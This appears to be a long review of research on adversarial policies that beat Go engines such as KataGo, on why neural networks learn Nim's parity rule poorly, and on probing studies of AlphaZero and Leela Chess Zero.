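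If KataGo merely needed more varied rings, the attacks should have run out or become much harder to find. With 256 visits, the network soon learned to beat each adversary it trained against in more than 95% of games, though it rarely reached 100%, even against such weak play. But the ninth adversary, which the network had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All the training that produced that adversary took 26% as much computation as training the network.

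All nine adversaries captured rings, but in different ways. The first put a small living group inside the ring and led the network to form a ring with an eye. The second built a very large inner group. The fourth to sixth surrounded an area first and let KataGo enter it, so the ring formed around a group at the edge. The seventh and eighth relied on ko, a situation in which the players can take turns capturing a single stone. The ninth made a tiny diamond-shaped group, which the network surrounded with a square.

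These differences hardly matter to a person. In every case the defender can capture the inner group before losing the ring, because that group has few liberties and no way to escape. Tseng and colleagues estimate that an amateur would find the right defence virtually every time. How well the network defends depends on details that a player who understood rings could ignore, which suggests that the network had learned the particular attacks and not the general concept.

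Each version of the network continued to beat nearly all earlier adversaries, at least when it searched 16 or more positions. The commenter who thought convolutional networks might be unable to detect large circles had instead predicted an endless cycle, in which the network would learn to defend against rings in one corner, lose to rings in another, and forget the first defence while learning the second. However, the training data still included games from every earlier round, which made forgetting less likely. The ninth adversary also beat all the earlier versions of the network, so it probably exploited an old weakness rather than one that the training had created.

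To check that the network had not just learned to resist one line of attackers, the researchers trained another adversary from an early version of the original, from before it had discovered rings. The new adversary also discovered a ring, this time elongated and with many loose stones in atari around it. Two pairs of KataGo's stones with a gap between them normally count as safely connected, because KataGo can still join them if the opponent plays in the gap. The adversary led the network to build such links into the ring, then surrounded the ring and threatened to cut one of the links. The network connected the stones, which filled its own last liberty, and lost the whole ring. It could have captured one of the loose stones instead.

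This adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the network, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. A third attacker, which began its games by passing several times, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The nine rounds made the network harder to beat when it searched deeply, at least for new adversaries trained with modest computation. The adversaries' failures against deep search are weak evidence of safety, because progress in training adversaries is hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that also worked against deep search.

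The defence weakened the network, which lost 66% of its games against the undefended version when both used 4,096 visits. Finding attacks also took about 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, with 5,114 GPU-days spent training the adversaries over the nine rounds and 282 spent training the network. This limited how many kinds of ring the network could train on, so even this experiment does not show how KataGo would respond to a broad range of them.

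### A Go network without convolution

The third defence, a vision transformer, addressed the other half of Wu's explanation. It divides the board into small patches and uses attention, which lets it relate any patch directly to any other. FAR.AI, the institute that led the research, explains in *Beyond the Board* that this seemed promising because a convolutional network might have difficulty with rings larger than the area it processes at once, whereas a transformer processes the entire board.

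Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional part of KataGo's network with a 16-layer transformer that works on two-by-two patches of the board. They kept KataGo's inputs and output layers, and trained the new network from scratch on games it played against itself. Training took 563 GPU-days. FAR.AI's project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates the resulting program as just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

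The transformer was still vulnerable. After the researchers continued training the original adversary against it, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. Without that extra training, it still won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. That rate is low, but the original adversary loses to human amateurs and had trained only against convolutional networks. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

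The result shows that convolution isn't necessary for the vulnerability, but convolution may still make it worse. The transformer had about 3% as much training as the KataGo network that the original adversary beat, and the researchers acknowledge that a much deeper transformer might do better. The attack also took more compute relative to its victim's training than the other attacks did. The adversary's extra training took less compute than the transformer's training, but its total training took more than four times as much.

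The failure also doesn't show that the transformer judges rings by the same faulty method as KataGo. Attention lets the network use information from the far side of the board when it evaluates a stone, but to count a group's liberties it still has to work out which stones belong to the group. Stones can be connected through a long chain of neighbours, and a network might learn a shortcut for recognising such chains that fails on rings. Researchers would need to examine the internal computations of both networks to find out whether they use the same method.

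The team had earlier tried to weaken the effect of convolution by enlarging the area each point draws information from in a single layer, but this also brought no improvement. Those networks were trained on old KataGo games, though, so they may have inherited KataGo's misjudgements.

### Mixing convolution and attention

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from combining the two designs. Its network, ResTNet, alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks so that it can read local shapes and relate distant parts of the board. The mixture seems to help in ordinary play. Against a set of KataGo opponents on 9 by 9 boards, six-block networks won 54.6% of games with only convolutional blocks, 39.9% with only transformer blocks, and 60.8% with the best mixture.

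For the full-sized board, the researchers trained a ten-block mixed network (ResTNet) and a ten-block convolutional one on the same million games between strong human players. They then took 24 games that the original adversary had played against KataGo and had each network predict who would own each point at the end, from 1 for Black to −1 for White, with 0 meaning complete uncertainty. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet.

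On that scale, a network that confidently gave every point to the wrong player would score 4, and one that always answered 0, indicating uncertainty, would score 1. ResTNet's average is slightly worse than always answering 0. It could get this average by being confidently wrong in about a quarter of the cases and right in the rest, since a quarter of 4 is 1. The playing results fit that explanation. Each network played the adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings in which a ring was already forming, for a total of 720 games per network. The attack succeeded against the convolutional network in 70.4% of its games and against ResTNet in 23.9%.

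ResTNet was also better at ladders, in which one player chases a group in a zigzag across the board and the outcome can depend on a stone far away. Ju and colleagues froze each network and trained an added output to predict whether the group would escape. Accuracy was 59.2% for the convolutional network and 80.0% for ResTNet. Half the test positions were escapes and half were captures, but these scores are not directly comparable with the 50% expected from guessing, because uncertain predictions counted as wrong.

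ResTNet played only the existing adversary, which had learned to beat KataGo, and no new one was trained against it. KataGo's retrained network cut that adversary's win rate to zero and then lost to that adversary's successors, so ResTNet's lower loss rate is weak evidence of how it would fare against an opponent trained to beat it. The comparison does show that, with the same training games, a mixed design judges these particular rings better. That supports a weaker version of Wu's claim, in which convolution makes rings harder to learn but is not the only obstacle.

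KataGo has since adopted transformers, though for strength and efficiency. The notes for version 1.16.5 list experimental support for training them, but the playing engine could not yet run them. According to KataGo's training site, version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official release to support them. The main run received its first transformers on 25 August, and its highest-rated network is now a transformer. The developers think training problems are still holding these networks back.

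The release notes do not mention rings, and no one appears to have published a test of the new networks on them. The new networks would test the effect of architecture better than Tseng's transformer because they are much stronger. But their training run has included ring positions since 2022, so any resistance to attack might come from the data instead. A fair comparison would train a transformer and a convolutional network on the same games, then attack each with fresh adversaries given equal budgets.

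### The gift attack

One attack on the December 2023 network exploited a rule about repetition and did not involve rings. Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier position, since otherwise the players could capture and recapture the same stones forever, but rule sets differ on what counts as the same position. Positional superko considers only the stones, while situational superko also requires that it be the same player's turn.

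KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, and the adversary captures both by playing a single stone. Positional superko forbids KataGo from capturing that stone in return, because this would restore the board to how it was before KataGo added its stone. Situational superko would allow the recapture, because it was KataGo's turn in the earlier position and would now be the adversary's. The adversary sets up the position so that KataGo's failure to recapture brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life.

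The gift of two stones is a blunder under any rules, because KataGo gains nothing from it even when it can recapture. A person would not offer them. The adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits after training with 6% as much computation as the network. *Adversarial policies in Go* notes that it did much less well against deeper search. The trap is only two or three moves deep, so search can find it more easily than it can find the problem with a ring.

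Wu found that the network's raw outputs in these positions did not change when he switched from one superko rule to another. The two inputs form a minimal pair, differing only in the rule, and the predictions should have differed. The network receives the rule as part of its input, so in these positions the rule looks like an unused concept. Whether the network ever computes that the recapture will be illegal is a separate question, which would require probing its activations. KataGo's input does mark moves that superko forbids, but only for the current turn, and the recapture becomes relevant two moves after the gift.

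Wu's suggested explanation resembles his account of rings. The choice of superko rule affects the best move in far fewer than one position in a thousand. The shape used in the gift attack appears in ordinary games, but usually after a different order of moves, when it is harmless. The network has therefore seen many examples where the shape is safe and very few where the rule makes it dangerous.

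Miscounting a ring's liberties could not produce this blunder, so that diagnosis cannot explain all of KataGo's vulnerability. Both weaknesses may still arise because training gives a network little reason to learn the exceptions to a rule of thumb that almost always works. The gift attack was also easier to patch. After KataGo's developer added examples to the training data, the adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. But Tseng and colleagues did not train a new gift adversary against the patched network, which is the test that the ring defences failed.

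### Self-play or too many kinds of ring

Because convolution is not the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself meets opponents with the same strength and blind spots. If the program fails to recognise that a large ring is vulnerable, neither side attacks one, so neither learns to defend one. Training can then settle into a state where both sides misjudge rings and their games never correct the error. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of strategies, or using methods that aim for play no opponent can exploit, as DeepMind's DeepNash did for the board game Stratego.

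The comparison in ResTNet's favour also suggests that self-play is not necessary for the error, although Ju and colleagues do not discuss this. Their convolutional network learned from human games rather than self-play, yet it lost to the ring attack 70% of the time. The network was fairly small, and weakness at Go may explain some of those losses, but its evaluations of the rings were also badly wrong. Human games, like self-play games, contain few such rings. Wu remarks that a notable case comes up in top professional play only once every few years, and is then usually news in the Go world.

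In his reply to the failed defences, Wu also starts from the scarcity of examples, but he thinks many more are needed than it first appears, because fights involving rings vary in so many ways. The ring may be large or small, tightly or loosely connected, and may have a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring may be racing to capture a group outside it, and ko may give one side extra time. Ten such features with only two possibilities each would give 1,024 combinations.

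Ordinary fights between large groups are just as varied, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn. In Wu's view, too little of that knowledge carries over to rings. An adversary therefore has many weaknesses to exploit, finds one or two more or less by chance, and has no incentive to find others. On this account, we can infer little from the kind of ring an adversary settles on.

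This fits the nine rounds of training well, since the network learned to resist each kind of ring but remained vulnerable to the next. It is also compatible with the suspicion that self-play is at fault, because self-play would explain why the examples are missing. The two views differ mainly about the remedy. If the trouble is that a program plays only itself, more varied opponents should expose the weakness and correct it. But if each kind of ring needs its own examples, varied opponents will help only as far as they produce enough kinds, and at 18 to 1, finding them takes a lot of resources.

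Wu's reply makes the liberty-counting hypothesis harder to test through defences. If counting the same liberties twice were the whole problem, a network that learned to count correctly should handle rings with any kind of group inside. The failure to generalise could mean the network never learned the correct count and only memorised which positions were dangerous. But the network might also have had several separate faults, such as misjudging eyes or races to capture, and corrected only some of them.

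An experiment could separate these possibilities by training a network on many kinds of ring and leaving some out. Probes for liberties and eyes before and after the training would show whether the network's readings had improved on the omitted kinds. If its liberty readings became accurate for those kinds but it still lost the rings, miscounted liberties could not be the whole explanation.

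## Ladders in Go and parity in Nim: concepts that self-play learns poorly

KataGo's developers tried to fix its errors with rings by adding training examples. A more direct remedy is to give a network the concept it handles badly, either by calculating the concept in ordinary code or by changing the input so that the network has less to compute. Go programmers did this for ladders years before anyone knew about the ring attack. Researchers have also tried versions of it for Nim, a children's game that networks learn poorly through self-play even though its winning rule is short.

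### A capture decided on the far side of the board

A ladder starts when the attacker puts a group in atari. The defender adds a stone, which gives the group two liberties, and the attacker fills one of them, putting the group in atari again. The same shape has moved one step along a diagonal. Each side has only one sensible move per turn, so the chase zigzags across the board, often for dozens of moves. If it reaches the edge or the attacker's stones, the attacker captures the group. If it reaches one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, the group escapes and the attacker is left with a string of weak stones to defend.

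A single stone fifteen lines away can decide whether starting a ladder is good or disastrous. Beginners learn to check for such a stone by looking along the diagonal, but Go programs of many designs misjudge ladders. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they do so mostly early in training or with little search, but sometimes even with thousands of visits per move.

Convolution is one likely reason networks learn ladders poorly, since information about a distant stone takes several layers to reach the start of the ladder. ResTNet's better ladder predictions are consistent with this explanation. Search could play the ladder out, but the result may be forty moves away, and the search goes that deep only if the network keeps rating the line highly. Long ladders are also rare in training games, because strong players can foresee the result and seldom play them out.

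### Finding the ladder computation in Leela Zero

Haoxing Du studied how Leela Zero handles ladders because its input, unlike KataGo's, includes no information specifically about them. It contains only the stones over the last eight turns and which colour is to move. She examined its largest network, which has 40 layers of 256 channels, without search.

Du built 50 pairs of boards that showed the start of a ladder and differed only in whether a breaker was present. The policy gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one, so the network can read at least some ladders.

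To find where it does so, she copied activations from the board with the breaker into the network's run on the board without it, a method called activation patching. She measured the effect as

(log p_patched − log p_without) / (log p_with − log p_without),

where p is the probability of the ladder move. A result of 0 means that the copied activations made no difference, and 100% means that they accounted for the whole difference between the boards.

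Copying channel 118 in the first five layers changed only 1,805 numbers (five grids of 19 by 19) but had an effect of 79.9%, enough to lower the probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. The network also reads the ladder about as early as it can. Information travels at most two points per layer in each direction, so on one of Du's boards the breaker needed at least four layers to affect the ladder move, and channel 118 clearly differed between the two boards by then.

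Channel 118 seems to record whether the defender has a stone in the right place, and other parts of the network must detect the ladder itself. When Du moved a stone so that there was no ladder, the policy changed completely but the channel hardly changed. The channel is used only for ladders running in one direction. Two students who worked with Du found similar channels for the other three directions, so the network appears to have learned the same fact separately for each one.

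How the network computes channel 118 is less clear. Du identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that contribute to it, but together they reproduced an effect of only 31.5%.

Du's evidence is stronger than the comparison of KataGo's activations on rings because she intervened on the network. But it explains how the network judges ladders correctly, not why it misjudges them. Her boards used ladders of two starting lengths, and the network was much less accurate on shorter and longer ones. She suspects that long ladders were too rare in training. Replacing channel 118's values with the correct ones while the network processes a ladder it misreads would show whether the error arises before or after that channel.

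Du also correctly predicted an odd behaviour from the network's weights, which showed that it computes the value of passing partly from activations in the third row from the bottom. She built a board whose best moves lay in that row, along with three rotated copies. The four positions are equivalent in Go, but the network was two to three times as likely to pass on the original board as on the rotated ones.

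No comparable study has examined Leela Zero's occasional failure to see that a large group is in atari. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes the known examples as very large groups in slightly unusual situations that an intermediate player would judge correctly.

### Ladders and liberties computed by ordinary code

KataGo does not have to learn to read ladders because ordinary code works out which stones a ladder would capture and marks them in the network's input. Similar code marks groups with few liberties and areas that are safe even if their owner keeps passing. The code runs on every position the search examines, so the marks stay up to date.

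*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* tested these inputs by training a version of KataGo without them and without two small rules that shorten the end of the game. That version learned noticeably more slowly, but the difference accounted for only a small part of KataGo's advantage over earlier programs. The test measured general strength, not ladder mistakes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* says the ladder input solved the ladder problem and the liberty input reduced oversights about captures, but gives no error rates for either.

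The ladder input works better because it directly indicates what the network has to determine, whether the attacker can capture the stones. A liberty count gives only a small part of this information. A group whose only liberties are its two eyes is safe, while a ring with two liberties may be about to die, but the liberty input marks both the same way. It also marks only groups with three or fewer liberties, and by then it may be too late to save a ring. The cyclic exploit therefore worked even though the network had this input.

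Wang's team points out that programmers can supply a concept only if they know it is missing. The team did not know about the weakness with rings until its adversary learned to exploit it. Some concepts are also too hard to code. KataGo's developer repaired another known weakness, a family of very complicated openings, by adding a large collection of variations to the training data.

A position the team built by hand shows how narrow such a repair can be. Black has several disconnected groups and can win by joining two of them whenever White plays between them. This takes a long series of simple, correct replies, as a ladder does, but the ladder code does not help because the position is not a ladder. When KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time.

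### The winning rule in Nim

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. It is an impartial game, meaning that in any position the same moves are available to both players. In Go and chess, by contrast, each player has their own pieces.

Which player is winning in Nim depends on the nim-sum, or exclusive-or, of the heap sizes. When the heap sizes are written in binary, the nim-sum has a 1 in each column that contains an odd number of 1s and a 0 in each column that contains an even number. If the nim-sum is zero, the player to move loses against correct play.

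Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary. The left column has two 1s, the middle column one and the right column two, so the nim-sum is 010, or 2. The player to move can therefore win by making the nim-sum zero, which requires flipping the middle digit of one heap. A move must make a heap smaller, and flipping that digit would turn 4 into 6 and 5 into 7. The only winning move is to reduce 3 to 1, which leaves 1, 4 and 5.

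The rule works because every move changes exactly one heap. If the nim-sum is zero, any move turns at least one even column odd, so the opponent receives a nonzero nim-sum. If the nim-sum is not zero, some heap has a 1 in the leftmost odd column, and flipping that heap's digits in all the odd columns shrinks the heap and makes the nim-sum zero. A player who leaves a nim-sum of zero can therefore do so again on every later turn until no counters are left.

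### Why examples teach so little about parity

Each digit of the nim-sum is a parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even, and parity depends equally on every item counted. In a game with heaps of 3 and 4 and a hidden heap of 0 to 7 counters, the position is lost for the player to move if the hidden heap has 7 counters and won otherwise. Whatever the two visible heaps are, exactly one of the eight hidden values makes the position lost, so seeing two of the three heaps gives no information about who is winning.

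Parity is a bad fit for the way neural networks learn. Training usually finds a rough rule that does slightly better than chance and then improves it. In chess, counting the pieces on half the board is a useful start. With parity, if all inputs are equally likely, a rule that ignores even one digit does no better than guessing, so training gets almost no signal about how to improve.

Self-play makes the problem worse because the network learns who is winning from games that contain mistakes. Riis (2024), in *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, analyses games in which each move is wrong with probability ε and every mistake reverses the result. If mistakes are independent, a game of L moves has the right winner with probability

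1/2 + (1 − 2ε)^L / 2.

If players make mistakes on 10% of moves and the game lasts 16 moves, this is 51.4%. Real mistakes are not independent, but the calculation shows how quickly the training signal can disappear.

### From five heaps to seven

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. They then trained others with an added heap of 11, or added heaps of 11 and 13. They used an LSTM, a network that reads its input one item at a time and keeps a running memory, because such a network can in principle compute parity. The nim-sum gives the right answer for every position, so they could check the value output and the policy's top-ranked move directly.

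| Heaps | Possible positions | Value output correct | Policy's favourite move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% | right about 40% of the time, far better than random |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% | smaller advantage over random |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50%, the same as guessing | almost no better than random |

The usual signs of progress were misleading. The seven-heap program kept improving against its own earlier versions until about the 420th round of training, and its training error fell. Zhou and Riis therefore distinguish a champion, which wins from the standard starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any legal position. On the five-heap starting position, their program gave the winning move a probability of 97.9%.

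They use the term blind spot for a position in which the program completely overlooks the best move. One example has heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9. The only winning move is to take 7 counters from the heap of 9, but the policy gave a probability of 97.4% to taking 8. Of more than four million search steps, only about nine (0.00021%) went to the winning move. The value output correctly rated taking 8 as losing, so a good rating for taking 7 would have drawn the search to that move. The value output therefore probably misjudged taking 7.

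Search sometimes makes up for a poor policy. In one six-heap position, the four moves the policy rated highest all lost, but the winning move had 53.7% of the search after 65,536 steps and 99.1% after four million. On the seven-heap starting position, the network gave the search almost no guidance, because the policy spread its probability nearly evenly and the value output rated every move as roughly even. After four million steps, the winning moves of taking 7 from the heap of 11 and 11 from the heap of 13 had 1.15% and 0.65% of the search.

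### What the control experiments leave open

Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments on the five-heap game. In the first, they replaced the network with tables that stored a separate entry for every position. The policy table reached about 80% accuracy, twice the network's figure, so the training procedure can produce good moves when no generalisation is needed. But the value table did no better than the network, and we cannot infer from a table what would happen on a board too large to memorise.

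In the second, they gave each player their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the program learned it within ten rounds of training. This rules out a basic fault in the program or in how it represents the board. But the game is so easy that success is weak evidence about parity in particular. A better control would be a game without parity that is otherwise as hard as Nim.

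In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) tested an AlphaZero-style program on Connect Four, which is not an impartial game. The program made at least one mistake in each of 60 test games and chose a best move in only 33 of 56 sampled positions. So imperfect play is not limited to games that depend on parity. The parity explanation more specifically predicts that play will collapse to guessing as the board grows, as happened in Nim.

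Theory also supports this. Riis proves that networks with a fixed number of layers, and with weights and thresholds that stay within a fixed range, can compute no more than a simple kind of logic circuit. Mathematicians have shown that such circuits cannot compute parity on long inputs without becoming enormous. Playing Nim well requires computing parity. With one heap of 2 and many heaps of 0 or 1, the only winning move reduces the 2 to 1 if the number of 1s is odd and to 0 if it is even.

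The theorem does not explain the seven-heap result, because it concerns inputs that grow without limit and does not cover LSTMs, which take more steps as their input gets longer. Zhou and Riis chose an LSTM because it can represent parity, so their result is better evidence that self-play failed to teach it parity than for their own explanation, that the network cannot represent it. They also did not search widely for better settings, and they note that their network treats the order of the heaps as meaningful, although order does not matter in Nim.

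The diagnosis in Nim thus rests on theory and behaviour. Zhou and Riis did not probe their networks' activations for parity, and Riis and Kong and colleagues also evaluated networks by their moves and results in later experiments. A probe would help most with the five-heap network, which might have learned something about the nim-sum or only memorised many of the 3,840 positions. If a linear probe succeeded on positions left out of training, that would be unusually convincing evidence that the network had computed parity, because the probe cannot compute it from the raw digits by itself.

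Queen Mary University of London's notice *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws* (2026) announces the research's publication in the journal *Machine Learning* and suggests that more abstract representations or hybrid methods may help.

### Showing the network the previous position

The equivalent of KataGo's ladder input would be a nim-sum computed in code and given to the network, which would leave little to learn. Riis made a subtler change, showing the network the previous position as well as the current one. If the nim-sum was zero before the opponent moved, the new nim-sum depends only on the heap that changed.

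In the earlier example, the player left heaps of 1, 4 and 5. Suppose the opponent reduces 5 to 3. In binary, this changes 101 to 011, which flips the left and middle digits. The player must now flip the same digits in another heap, and can do so by reducing 4 (100) to 2 (010). This leaves 1, 2 and 3, whose nim-sum is zero. The player found which digits to flip by comparing 5 with 3, without combining all the heaps.

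Riis tested this with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. He trained two otherwise identical networks on examples drawn from a set of a million, each labelled with all the winning moves. The network given only the current position chose a winning move 7.9% of the time, about as often as random play. The one also given the previous position did so 99.998% of the time.

As the network learned the rule, its accuracy stayed near 54% for many rounds of training before rising. Riis suggests that the network was using a shortcut. The last digit of the nim-sum was 1 in 53.55% of the positions, so always assuming a 1 would give about that accuracy.

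The result supports the parity diagnosis, because the network succeeded once it no longer had to combine all 20 heaps. But the network may not have learned the nim-sum. In every example the previous position had a nim-sum of zero, so the network could learn to answer the last move without judging the whole position. If the opponent moves from a position whose nim-sum is not zero, the same reply no longer wins. Riis proposes using search to find the first winning move, but his experiment did not test that. The experiment also used labelled examples, and he does not claim that self-play would find the same solution.

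### Reading the nim-sum from simulated games

Riis's other change kept the single position but gave the network four policies, each of which plays out a game by a simple rule. The first always removes one counter. From 3, 4 and 5 the game lasts 12 moves, and because 12 is even, the last digit of the nim-sum is 0. The second removes two counters when a heap has at least two, and otherwise one. That game lasts 7 moves, and an odd number here means the middle digit differs from the last, so it is 1. The third removes four where it can, and otherwise one. It takes 6 moves, and an even number here means the left digit matches the last, so it is 0. The three digits form 010, the correct nim-sum.

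With all four policies, the program correctly classified all 2,000 test positions as won or lost. With only the first, it scored 76.8%, close to the theoretical 76.7%. The last digit identifies only the won positions with an odd nim-sum, and 8 of the 15 possible nonzero nim-sums are odd, so the expected accuracy on an even mix of won and lost positions is 1/2 + 1/2 × 8/15.

Few explanations of a network's failures predict an error rate this closely. But the success came mostly from the design, since Riis worked out the four rules himself and trained the network to imitate them. The network had to learn only which counters to remove, because the counting was done through simulated games.

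### Chomp and the limits of correct answers

Kong and colleagues tested whether giving a program extra positions helps it play Chomp, another impartial game. Players take turns choosing a square from a rectangular grid and removing it along with every square below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. The program learned by self-play and took the three most recent positions as input.

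The extra positions did not help in Chomp. On a 9 by 10 board, the ordinary program chose a winning move 60.9% of the time when one existed, compared with 48.3% for the program with extra positions. On a 10 by 11 board, the figures were 47.4% and 46.3%. Kong and colleagues explain that a move in Chomp can remove a large block of squares, so comparing two positions does not reveal a simple change as it does in Nim. Riis's input works in Nim because it suits that game's rule.

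They then used an exact solver to label winning moves during training. On the 10 by 11 board, the program went from no perfect games to 60 out of 60, but when they tested it on positions reached by random moves, it found a winning move in only 29 of 35. On the 9 by 10 board, it played only 34 perfect games out of 60 but found a winning move in all 34 sampled positions. Samples this small are weak evidence of which board it had learned better.

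Kong and colleagues suggest that the program may be unreliable in positions that perfect play never reaches, which are the positions an adversary would look for. The program was playing itself in all 60 perfect games, but an opponent trained against it might find the mistakes that turned up in the random sample.

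## Chess engines: what probing finds, and the weaknesses it has not explained

For KataGo's rings and for Nim, the failures are clear, but there is little evidence about what the networks represent. In chess, by contrast, researchers have found many concepts inside the networks, but they have rarely examined what the networks represent in positions the engines misjudge.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

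AlphaZero learned chess as it learned Go, by playing against itself, so nobody taught it human ideas about the game. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether it had learned them anyway. Some of the concepts tested came from Stockfish 8, a conventional engine with hand-written formulas for material (the pieces each side has), mobility, king safety, threats and space. The researchers coded another 116 themselves, mostly narrower features such as forks, pins and details of pawn structure.

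"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" trained linear probes on positions from human games, one for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers, and repeated this at many points in a training run of a million steps. It scored numerical concepts by r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always predicting the average.

For Stockfish's total score of a position, r² was very low until about 16,000 training steps. By 64,000 steps it was above 0.75 from the tenth layer onward, and it levelled off at about 128,000 steps. Many other concepts began to improve at around 32,000 steps, when AlphaZero's opening play was also changing quickly. A second training run gave much the same results.

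Probe accuracy on whether the opponent threatens checkmate rose all the way through the network, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead without any search. Accuracy on Stockfish's overall measure of threats instead peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. Later layers may have discarded that information or encoded it nonlinearly, so a linear probe of the last layer alone would miss it.

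Some concepts, mostly about pawns, were hard to detect with probes at any layer. McGrath and colleagues do not infer that AlphaZero lacks these concepts, because their probes could use only a small share of the activations. This limit makes a concept harder to detect when the relevant pieces are spread over many squares.

The study also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through, so its network has to anticipate the capture. The probe's errors therefore revealed a difference between the engines rather than a mistake by AlphaZero.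 The same method might be useful on positions that AlphaZero does misjudge, but this study used ordinary games.

### Concepts that AlphaZero has and grandmasters lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that no one had listed. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, prefer different moves.
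2. Search each position, and pair the line of play AlphaZero chooses with worse lines it rejected.
3. Find the sparsest vector v for which v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the chosen and rejected lines. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.
4. Train an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate the concept, and keep the vector only if this helps it find AlphaZero's moves in new ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
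5. Keep the vector only if activations from AlphaZero's own games reconstruct it better than activations from human games do. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%. The samples were small, as each player saw only 36 or 48 puzzles in all. There was no comparison group, so practice or easier puzzles in the last round might explain part of the gain.

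Schut and colleagues distinguish knowledge that people and machines share from knowledge that only one of them has. Their method looks for knowledge that only the machine has, but the weaknesses that matter for adversarial attacks involve knowledge that people have and the machine lacks. The method cannot find those weaknesses because it derives every concept from a distinction AlphaZero already makes when it chooses between lines of play.

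### Looking ahead inside Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine based on AlphaZero's design, distinct from the Go engine Leela Zero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero's policy network without search. The network is a 15-layer transformer with a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so an experimenter can change its representation of a single square.

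The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and a white rook then moves to h4, giving checkmate. If the network foresees the checkmate, its activations for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move.

To test this, the researchers copied activations from a slightly altered board, one square at a time, as Du did with ladders. At layer 10, replacing the activations for the destination of the player's second move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the first move's destination, the most sensitive square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

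They also found a part of layer 12 that carries information from the second move's destination square back to the first's. Setting one number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and considers several lines of play.

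### Right answers that later layers override

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles the network solves, but Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles it gets wrong. They passed each layer's activations through the network's output stage to see which move it would choose if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, the network would have chosen the winning move at an intermediate layer but chose a different move in its final output. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate.

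The look-ahead still worked in the puzzles the network failed to solve. Copying activations had similar but somewhat smaller effects, and a probe predicted the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. But 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. They used Stockfish 8's formulas to measure how the moves each layer favoured would affect king safety and threats, and found that late layers did shift towards safety. They then changed the activations at layer 13 to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats, which recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change solved 519 more and lost 129, while changes in random directions helped far less.

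This is the closest any of the chess studies comes to a full diagnosis. The winning move resembles an unused concept, although the look-ahead still raises that move's probability, but not by enough. However, the intervention is less specific than the headline figure suggests. It also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it may simply make the network more aggressive, which helps in puzzles.

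The explanation for the override is similar to Wu's account of rings. Such positions are probably too rare in self-play for the network to learn the correct move, and caution usually works. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so training on such positions would have taught the network to play it. The full engine also finds these moves if it searches enough.

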